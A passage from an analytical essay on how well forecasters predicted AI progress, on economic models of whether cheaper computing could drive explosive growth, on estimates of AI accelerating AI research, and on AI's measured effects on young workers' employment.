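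The tournament also gives little help in deciding whose view of the distant future to believe. The correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the risk that AI or other threats pose by 2100 were all close to zero.

### Good on benchmarks, poor on revenue

A survey at the end of 2024 separated technical progress from its effects more cleanly. It asked 421 people to forecast AI's test scores for 2025 along with its revenue, risks and public profile. Most respondents with experience in AI were fairly junior, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the results:

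| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

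The starting scores include o3's, which OpenAI announced shortly after the survey opened, so some respondents worked from lower scores. Even so, two of the five forecasts were almost exact, and only the Cybench forecast was far off.

The forecasts of effects were less accurate. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by December 2025. The actual rate was $30.4 billion. The error came partly from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19 billion.

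Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and similar weapons to "high". It did so, largely because its models could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Public concern rose less than expected. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

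Epoch AI suggested that respondents had less good data to extrapolate from for real-world effects. That seems right, and it means that forecasts of effects could improve as the records get longer. It does not support the near-term argument's second premise, that someone who can predict the technology can also predict its effects. The errors also went in different directions. The respondents underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, despite being unusually excited about it, and overestimated how much the public would worry.

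Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third among the 421, likewise reported that her forecasts were somewhat too high on most test scores and far too low on revenue, which she had predicted would be about $17 billion (Cotra, 2026).

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made much more ambitious forecasts. In it, AI takes over the programming work of AI companies during 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. A self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), estimated that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a milestone forecast for two years after publication would arrive after a little over three years.

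Because the scenario describes compounding growth, a moderate delay can hide a large error in the predicted quantity. If the scenario predicts four doublings and only 65% of them happen, the quantity grows sixfold instead of sixteenfold.

The grade is uncertain. It averages categories of prediction, and averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%. On METR's time horizon at 80% success, progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' forecasting model, but 66% of the pace in their published curve, which contained an error. The clearest technical miss was on SWE-Bench Verified, where the authors expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

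By August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The authors had removed old predictions from the comparison, including the test scores for mid-2025, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the world had been catching up with the scenario. Their largest error by then was about public attention to AI, which had barely changed on the survey question they used. They had also expected the Chinese government to consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had.

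Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which extrapolated trends to forecast human-level AI by 2027, has a comparable record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that openly available models would fade, was about what companies would do rather than how fast models would improve.

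### A forecast that lasted two months

Even a one-year extrapolation can go wrong if the forecaster extrapolates from the wrong period. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be less than about 40 hours. The record at the time was just under five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5.

In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. This did not show that any model had passed 24 hours, but in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called the 24-hour forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by December. The new model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and ten months remained.

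METR's doubling times explain most of the difference. Starting from Opus 4.5's release, the trend since 2019 gives about 20 hours by the end of 2026. The trend since 2023, as measured in January, gives 26, and the trend since 2024 gives 62. Cotra's forecast was near the slower two. At the end of January, METR released a revised task suite that shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises the 62 hours to about 110. That spring, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, also cut its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

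Cotra's forecast of 169 for the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2026 looked much more accurate. In August the AI Futures Project put the index at 161 and rising by 15 points a year, which would bring it to about 167 by then. Cotra could therefore be nearly right on one scale and wrong by a factor of four or more on another, even though both forecasts covered the same models and period. The index is logarithmic, so a small error on it can correspond to a very large one when measured in hours.

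### Driverless cars

The near-term argument also included predictions, and the first years it was meant to cover have passed. One of its main examples was Google's driverless car, which seemed to refute Levy and Murnane. In January 2012 Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that the challenge of automatic driving had "largely been met".

Google's project became Waymo, which now runs a paid driverless taxi service in several US cities. Waymo's published safety analyses have found that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But driverless cars in San Francisco have entered construction zones and obstructed fire engines, and Waymo has repeatedly recalled its software since 2024.

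Brynjolfsson and McAfee were right, contrary to Levy and Murnane, that computers could learn to drive, but they understated how much work remained. More than a decade later, driverless cars still had trouble with situations that most human drivers handle easily, such as construction zones and fire engines. These situations are rare, but a car without a driver must handle nearly all of them. Similarly, an AI model that finishes a task half the time is far from one that an employer could leave to do it unsupervised.

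The error would have mattered to someone planning in 2012. Ten years is the outer edge of the near term, and a young truck driver who believed the claim might have left the trade long before any machine could do the job. The technical forecast was eventually correct, but the date it implied for the effects was wrong by at least a decade.

### The jobless recovery

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's main claim was that rapid innovation explained the jobless recovery. One rival explanation was that the economy had not yet recovered enough.

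The rival explanation has held up better. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, unemployment was 10% in October 2009 and still 8.3% in January 2012, when the summary of their book appeared. By February 2020, just before the pandemic, it had fallen to 3.5%. People giving up the search for work can't fully explain the fall, because the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job also rose, from about 75% to just over 80%, roughly its level before the recession. If rapid innovation had been the main obstacle to hiring, hiring should have become harder through the 2010s as computers improved further.

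Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that low unemployment from the 1980s until 2007 had done much to discredit an earlier fear of technological displacement, which they associated with Jeremy Rifkin's 1995 book *The End of Work*. The decade after they wrote this did much to discredit their own account of the recovery. The cause they proposed was also weaker than they thought, since the fall in the cost of computing had begun to slow around 2005.

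Unemployment tests only part of what they said. They expected computers to reward some skills and make others worthless, which could hold down wages or widen inequality even when almost everyone has a job. They also described themselves as optimists and never forecast permanent mass unemployment. But they opened with the jobless recovery as evidence that the effects had already arrived, and there they mistook a slow recovery from a deep recession for a turning point in technology.

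They underestimated what computers would eventually do. In 2012 they described machines as "lousy general problem solvers" with little creative ability, and named creativity among the skills least likely to be automated. Thirteen years later, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard on mathematical olympiad problems, which require creative problem solving. The book's advice on which skills to learn gave readers little warning of this.

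### Lake Michigan in 2025

Kevin Drum attached the most specific date to the doubling argument. His 2013 article, quoted in *Kevin Drum’s Article about AI and Technology*, imagines filling an empty Lake Michigan by adding one fluid ounce of water in 1940, two ounces 18 months later, then four, and so on. After 70 years the lake has only a few inches of water here and there. By 2020 the water is 40 feet deep, and by 2025 the lake is full.

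Drum chose the lake because its volume in fluid ounces is close to a common estimate of the human brain's capacity in calculations per second. He was therefore forecasting that computers would have roughly the computing power of a brain by about 2025 and that machines as smart as people would follow by 2040.

Drum's arithmetic for the lake is right, but growth in computing per dollar fell behind the rate he assumed. If the water rises at his rate until 2005 and then at the rates Coyle and Hampton found for computing per dollar, with their last rate continuing to 2025, the lake ends up less than 1% full. The speed of the fastest supercomputers, by contrast, kept doubling in less than 18 months until at least 2015, because their owners were willing to pay for bigger machines. Whether the hardware forecast came true therefore depends on whether Drum's computer has to be affordable. His picture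 of 2040, with brain-like computers the size of a softball, suggests that it does.

Drum's prediction that AI would seem to come from nowhere has held up well. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI about one chance in 43 of a gold-medal performance by 2025. But AI reached that level while the price of computing was falling more slowly than Drum had assumed, and better training methods and larger budgets accounted for much of the progress. Someone relying only on his lake analogy would not have expected this for years.

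Mother Jones' *Welcome, Robot Overlords. Please don't fire us?* (2013) predicted that smart machines would "definitely take our jobs, and sooner than you think". The strong labor market of the late 2010s did not bear this out, although the field data of the mid-2020s are a separate question. Drum's evidence was that workers' share of national income had begun to fall about a decade earlier. The LessWrong post that quoted the article objected that the graph he linked to seemed to show a decline since around 1970, which makes it harder to blame on the latest computers. Introducing the article in Mother Jones' *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?* (2013), Drum had already predicted that economists would roll their eyes at his "rather casual use of macroeconomic trend statistics".

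## Economic models: when cheaper computing would speed up all growth

For decades computers improved by tens of percent a year while the economies that used them grew by about 3%. Economic models can explain how this was possible and what would have to change for the whole economy to grow as fast as computers improve. These explanations bear on two premises of the near-term argument: that the effects of computing grow along with it, and that the Singularity is remote.

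### The elasticity of demand for computation

In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2005), described two possible results of a thousandfold improvement in computers over 20 years. Computers might do mostly the same jobs as before, very fast and almost for free, in which case their contribution to growth would fade to nothing. Or digital methods might take over more and more of what people produce, as they had already done in photography and music, and each activity they took over would begin to improve at the computer industry's pace. When communications went digital around 1990, the sector's rate of technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to about 70%.

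Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage increase in the quantity people buy when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant ε, each halving of the price multiplies the quantity people buy by 2^ε and the amount they spend by 2^(ε − 1). The table starts with computing at 5% of all spending and holds everything else equal. The last column assumes the price halves every year, a continuous rate of about 69%. It uses the rule that an industry adds to growth roughly its share of spending times its rate of improvement.

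| Elasticity | Spending after each halving | Share after ten halvings | Yearly contribution to growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | down 13% | 1.25% | 0.9 points |
| 1.0 | unchanged | 5% | 3.5 points |
| 1.2 | up 15% | 20% | 14 points |

Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because growth can continue at its usual rate only if the elasticity stays very close to one. He suspected that it might stay there because many problems could resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvement requires exponentially more computation. Quiggin had not worked this through, but the derivation is short. Suppose, following Vinge's logarithmic rule, that the benefit people get from a quantity Q of computing is a × ln Q, where a is a constant. They keep buying until the benefit of one more unit, a/Q, equals its price p. Then pQ = a, so spending is the same at any price and the elasticity is exactly one,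 which would keep the economy on the knife-edge.

In 2005 Quiggin guessed that the actual elasticity was a bit above one. Nordhaus's historical figures allow a crude check. Between 1945 and 2000, the price of computing halved about 37 times, and computing's share of the US capital stock rose from 0.1% to 2.3%. If lower prices caused the whole rise, the elasticity was about 1.12. At that elasticity, the price would have to halve another 36 times for computing to reach half of the capital stock. That would take about 54 years at the old pace of one halving every 18 months, and more than 130 at the recent pace of GPUs. The check is crude because a share of capital is not a share of spending, and because people also found new uses for computers that would have raised demand at any price.

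In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) reposted an old review of Kurzweil's book with an introduction that applied the argument to AI. He wrote that tokens were becoming far cheaper and demand was growing fast, but perhaps not fast enough to earn the revenue that the owners of the largest data centers expected. If superintelligent agents emerged, he expected AI to grow until it took over the economy. Otherwise, it would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and investors would lose most of what they had put into data centers. He found the second outcome a bit more plausible and linked to a chart showing that spending on tokens had flattened.

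If spending stays flat while prices fall, that suggests an elasticity of about one rather than below one. The key measure is the share of income that customers spend on computing as it gets cheaper. Data center spending is a poor substitute because investors pay for data centers before the demand arrives.

### Nordhaus's economic singularity

Nordhaus also showed that changes in what people buy could never produce a singularity on their own. If consumers shifted all their spending to information goods, consumption would grow only as fast as the information industry. But in US data on 89 categories of consumption from 1929 to 2012, the goods whose prices fell fastest took a slightly shrinking share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

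Unbounded growth requires substitution in production. In Nordhaus's model, firms make output Y from labor L, which grows slowly or not at all, and information capital K, which improves at a constant rate h. Writing g( ) for a growth rate,

g(Y) = α × [h + g(K)] + (1 − α) × g(L)

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. In a competitive economy, it equals capital's share of national income. How α changes depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which measures how readily firms replace one with the other when their relative cost changes.

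- Below one, firms need both. Capital's share shrinks toward zero as it gets cheaper, and growth per person dies away.
- At exactly one, the share stays constant and so does growth.
- Above one, capital's share approaches 100%. Output then depends only on capital, and firms make capital out of output.

In the last case, each unit of capital produces more every year, so firms that reinvest a fixed fraction of their output add to capital at an ever faster rate. The growth rate eventually rises exponentially and without limit, as in Kurzweil's "double exponential", but output remains finite at every date.

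Nordhaus ran a simulation with constant labor, information capital that improved by 10% a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. After about 70 years, growth was too fast to fit on the chart. Wages rose too, and by year 80 they were growing by 200% a year even though almost all income went to the owners of capital. This result differs sharply from the falling wages that many people associate with automation, but it depends on labor remaining somewhat useful.

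### Six tests of the model

Nordhaus then looked for signs of this process in US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015. He counted growth of 20% a year as a singularity.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labor substitute with an elasticity above one | Close to one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
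| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Rising, though the share of computers had recently fallen | Weakly positive |
| Productivity surges outside information technology, revealing gains that official figures miss | No broad surge | Negative |

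In his sixth test, Nordhaus responded to Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who thought statisticians were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus agreed that they underestimated some gains, such as those from cell phones. But if firms elsewhere were using computers much better than the statistics showed, their productivity should have jumped.

Nordhaus extrapolated the trends in the two positive tests. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. At the recent rate of increase, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Extrapolating the test based on information capital gives a date more than a century away. These dates deserve little weight because they extend a short trend in a straight line for generations, whereas in the model effective capital grows faster and faster and raises capital's share. Nordhaus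 also doubted that computers had much to do with the rise in capital's share, since housing and measurement problems may explain a good part of it.

The fifth test is the most likely to give a different result with data from 2025 and 2026, because the data-center boom has probably reversed the decline in computers' share of capital. However, Nordhaus valued capital at current cost, so expensive memory chips would raise the share even if firms installed no more of them. The result of the fourth test could change too. Nordhaus adjusted his capital figures for quality, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, so a small part of the capital stock is now growing extremely fast. Neither change would show that computing can replace labor. A continued rise in capital's share, together with faster productivity growth in industries that use AI but don't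 produce it, would be better evidence.

A negative result on productivity is weak evidence that a singularity is far off, because growth in the simulation looked ordinary for decades. But Nordhaus's tests are evidence against the claim that economic data from the early 2010s showed a singularity.

### Bottlenecks

If firms can't replace the slow parts of production with the fast ones, the slow parts eventually make up most of its cost. Suppose computers can speed up the work that accounts for 80% of a product's cost, but people still have to do the other 20% at the old speed.

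| Speedup of the 80% | Output from the same resources | Slow part's share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% |
| 2-fold | 1.7 | 33% |
| 10-fold | 3.6 | 71% |
| 100-fold | 4.8 | 96% |
| Unlimited | 5 | 100% |

The first tenfold improvement more than triples output, but the second adds only about a third. The same arithmetic limits programs on multi-core chips. In 2005 Robb Lutton, one of Quiggin's readers, described a similar limit at his company, which had sold image-processing software to printers for 13 years. He said the time a job took had halved about once a decade over that period, rather than every two years, because memory and disks lagged so far behind processors.

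Work that still needs people limits productivity growth until all of it is automated. Nordhaus illustrated this with pilots. An airline that goes from two pilots per plane to one doubles their productivity, but going from one to none raises it infinitely. Likewise, automating 99% of the work can raise productivity at most a hundredfold, but automating all of it removes that limit. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, yet he expected no great acceleration in productivity. Nordhaus thought that if computers could do everything people do, productivity growth probably would accelerate greatly.

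The remaining work also changes. Innovation creates new tasks for people while it automates old ones, so new slow tasks can replace those that were automated. Nordhaus accepted this account of past automation but argued that sufficiently intelligent machines would also take over automation itself, and could then automate tasks faster than new ones appeared. The cost of the work that AI cannot yet do, including new kinds of work, is therefore much more relevant evidence than the number of tasks it can do.

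### Research as a feedback loop

AI research is a small industry where these bottlenecks could disappear earlier than elsewhere, and progress there improves the tools used for the research. In a research note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham complained that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean at least three different things: any feedback from AI to AI research, feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or AI that improves itself with no human help. In the accompanying paper, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoided the term and asked when an acceleration could sustain itself without extra people or computing power.

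The condition follows from a short calculation. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Let R be research effort, which combines people, AI systems and computing power for experiments. Based on an equation for innovation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995, and leaving out a constant, the growth rate of A is

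g = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If effort stays fixed and β is positive, growth slows as A rises. Steady growth has required more and more research in farming, semiconductors and other industries that economists have studied.

With AI, however, a rise in A produces more capable models, which add to research effort. If a 1% rise in A increases R by φ percent in this way, R is proportional to A^φ, and the equation becomes

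g = constant × A^(λφ − β)

Growth speeds up by itself when λφ is greater than β, or equivalently when

(λ/β) × φ > 1

The left-hand side is the strength of the loop. If it is below one, ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds to the research effort, and the acceleration fades. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential. If it stayed above one, A would grow hyperbolically and reach infinity on a finite date, though in practice something would weaken the loop first. Even fully automated research can slow down if ideas get harder to find quickly enough, a possibility that Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left out.

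*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number that must exceed one, like the number epidemiologists use for a disease. As with Good's threshold, a system can cross this threshold while trend lines still look ordinary, but progress can also be rapid without the system crossing it.

### Estimates of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues estimate roughly what the condition requires. They set λ/β at one because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been tripling every year. Each tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to a model's ECI score. The next tripling requires three times the research effort, so to meet the condition, those seven points must triple that effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point.

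They compared this threshold with experience at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that a newer model had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point, which Cunningham and colleagues considered very likely an overestimate, partly because staff were rating their own work and labor is only one input to research. Reaching the threshold would have required nearly a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

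The comparison depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table shows the same calculation with only that rate changed.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

By Epoch AI's estimate, which is the highest and covers every stage of training, 9% would already be over the threshold. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calibration is therefore weak evidence that the loop was still below one. Whitfill and Cunningham called it a very loose first draft and could not rule out a long and rapid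 acceleration. The calibration would improve most with a good measurement of how much more research a company gets done when it moves from one model to the next.

The average may also hide a rise. Cunningham and colleagues pointed out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had. In tests of research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

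But the loop could weaken in several ways. AI might improve only some parts of training. If two necessary stages each use half the computing power and AI reduces one stage's use to almost nothing, the total still falls by only about half. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Good data could run short. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would not provide it.

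The severity of that last limit depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and intellectual labor, the same kind of parameter as in Nordhaus's model. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, but their two versions of the model gave contradictory answers. Randomly assigning research teams different amounts of computing power could settle the question, but the experiment would be expensive.

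### METR's visit to Anthropic

The most direct evidence of a strong loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's version of the capability index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The team would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

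METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 1.9, for example, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would still have risen to about 1.2. METR thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year.

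Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks. The public estimate also varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR calculated it, and including models from other developers reduced it to 1.4. This reduction could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. News reports tended to omit the restriction to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) wrote simply that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

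Still, the finding should carry some weight, because many informed people had predicted otherwise. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15–30% in 2026, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

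### From twice the pace to ten times the labor

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling research labor. Progress comes from both better algorithms and larger training runs, so if the runs grow no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Better algorithms in turn depend on both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so researchers must do four to nine times as much work. The easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace. Cotra estimated that researchers would by then need a speedup of perhaps tenfold, and noted that Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

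A twelvefold gain is not comparable to the one that Cunningham and colleagues' threshold required, although the two look similar. The staff were using internal models, probably well over 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point is lower. Also, under Cotra's own assumption about experiments, twelve times the labor provides only about three and a half times the research effort.

Nor does a doubled pace show that the loop has passed one. Suppose that people and computing power keep growing at their old rates. In the feedback equation, algorithmic progress then eventually settles at

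old pace / (1 − loop strength)

A loop of strength 0.5 permanently doubles the pace of algorithmic progress without causing runaway acceleration. The figure of 9% per ECI point implies a strength of about 0.6, which would make the pace about two and a half times what it was. That is within the range Cotra derived from METR's finding. The September calibration and the November assessment are therefore compatible, though they can look like evidence for opposite sides. They would conflict if the pace kept rising while hiring and chip supply grew as before. One year of data since the acceleration, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is too little to show whether the pace has settled at a new level or will keep rising.

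Cotra considered the climb a reasonable default and wrote that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. That conclusion requires a feedback loop with a gain above one, or at least a gain that keeps rising. METR's public figures do not establish either.

Karthik Tadepalli disputed the 80% figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli calculated that allowing for this would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't resolve this objection, since experiments use separate computing power. Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit, because one could also credit AI with making the extra experiments worth running. But the disagreement matters for forecasts,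 because AI can multiply labor quickly, whereas adding chips takes factories, electricity and money. In the model Tadepalli used, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so ten times the labor gives 3.5 times the progress if computing power stays fixed and ten times if computing power also grows tenfold. Figures for Anthropic's spending on experiments, if they were public, would do much to settle the argument.

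Naam's comparison of benchmarks with actual use at AI companies suggests that benchmark scores overstate how much AI adds to research, which is another reason to doubt that an explosion is imminent.

### From AI research to the whole economy

Even a feedback loop above one might run mainly inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguished the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most work requires, and thought the narrow abilities were more likely to accelerate in the near term. The acceleration would be concentrated in tasks that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. Discoveries there could come very quickly while hospitals, builders and schools improved at their usual pace, and these slower sectors would be bottlenecks that limited how much the discoveries added to national income. The Singularity could then be close by Good's definition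 but still distant by Nordhaus's.

In a second loop, more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make the next models more capable. This loop is slower, but it relieves the shortage of computing power that could stall the first one. Local political opposition also limits it, and led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026. For now, most of the money comes from investors rather than customers, and the investors expect revenue to catch up. Whether revenue catches up depends on Quiggin's elasticity.

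## Field data: effects on work, output, security and energy

By late 2026 AI models could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, but this had little visible effect on overall US employment and productivity. The clearest change in the labor market affects people in their early twenties whose occupations involve many tasks AI can do.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote *Race Against the Machine*, returned to its subject with much better data in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an update of a study first released in August 2025. He and his co-authors used anonymous records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in total. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models, split the ranking into fifths, and followed employment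 in each from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came from hiring. They left their jobs less often than before, and their rate of leaving fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed.

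At about the same time, interest rates rose, starting in March 2022, and technology firms cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap hardly changed when they allowed for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates or left out computer occupations. They also used Anthropic's data on whether people in each occupation mostly have its model Claude do a task for them or help them do it. Young people's employment fell where Claude mostly did the task, but not where it mostly helped. The effect weakened steadily with age. This is their best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

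Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but only 9 points after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation. The smaller figure is the better estimate if college graduates fared worse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling. But if AI replaces knowledge taught in college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

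Young people's employment in exposed occupations grew unusually fast early in the pandemic, then fell back. By November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, their employment relative to other occupations had returned to about its 2018–2019 level, so the end of that boom does not fully explain the later decline.

More seriously, the gap is much smaller in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. For 2022 to 2024, the survey shows a difference of about 2 points between the most and least exposed fifths, with an interval that includes zero, while the payroll data show 13 points. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. ADP's clients in the sample also tend to be larger firms. The payroll study is therefore strong evidence that these employers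 hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, but weaker evidence of how large the decline was nationwide or how much of it AI caused.

### Denmark and the missing effect

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular employer uses it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured actual use by surveying 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared changes in earnings and hours since ChatGPT's release between chatbot users and similar non-users. The differences were close to zero, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 2%.

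The same decline in young people's employment appeared in Denmark's exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut early-career hiring more than others. This is good evidence that firms' own use of chatbots did not cause the early part of the decline there.

The comparison could still miss some effects. A firm whose staff don't yet use AI might stop hiring because it expects AI to improve, or because it is losing customers to a competitor that uses AI. The records also end in December 2024, before AI systems that carry out long programming tasks on their own were widely used.

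Humlum and Vestergaard did find changes within jobs. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Across the survey, 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work. That does not reduce their recorded hours, and it raises their pay only if the employer notices and rewards the extra work.

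### A test of the whole labor market

The Budget Lab at Yale University looked for disruption across all occupations. Writing for Brookings, its researchers reasoned that large-scale automation should reduce the number of people in the jobs at greatest risk. They tracked the mix of occupations with an index of dissimilarity, which in its standard form is

D = ½ × Σ |s(i, now) − s(i, then)|

The term s(i) is the share of all workers who are in occupation i, and the sum runs over every occupation. If 1% of all workers move from clerical jobs to nursing, one share falls and the other rises by one percentage point, and D is 1%. The researchers compared the change in D since ChatGPT's release with its change after the arrival of personal computers and the internet. Their early 2026 update described "stability, not major disruption", as quoted in Fortune (2026). An analysis dated October 14, 2026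 still found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

This is consistent with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. Even a 19% shortfall in this exposed group amounts to only about 1% of all jobs, spread over many occupations and several years. Ordinary movement between jobs could easily hide it in a national index. Changes within an occupation don't affect D, as the newsletter writer davefriedman argued in criticizing the Yale study.

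### Newer data from 2026

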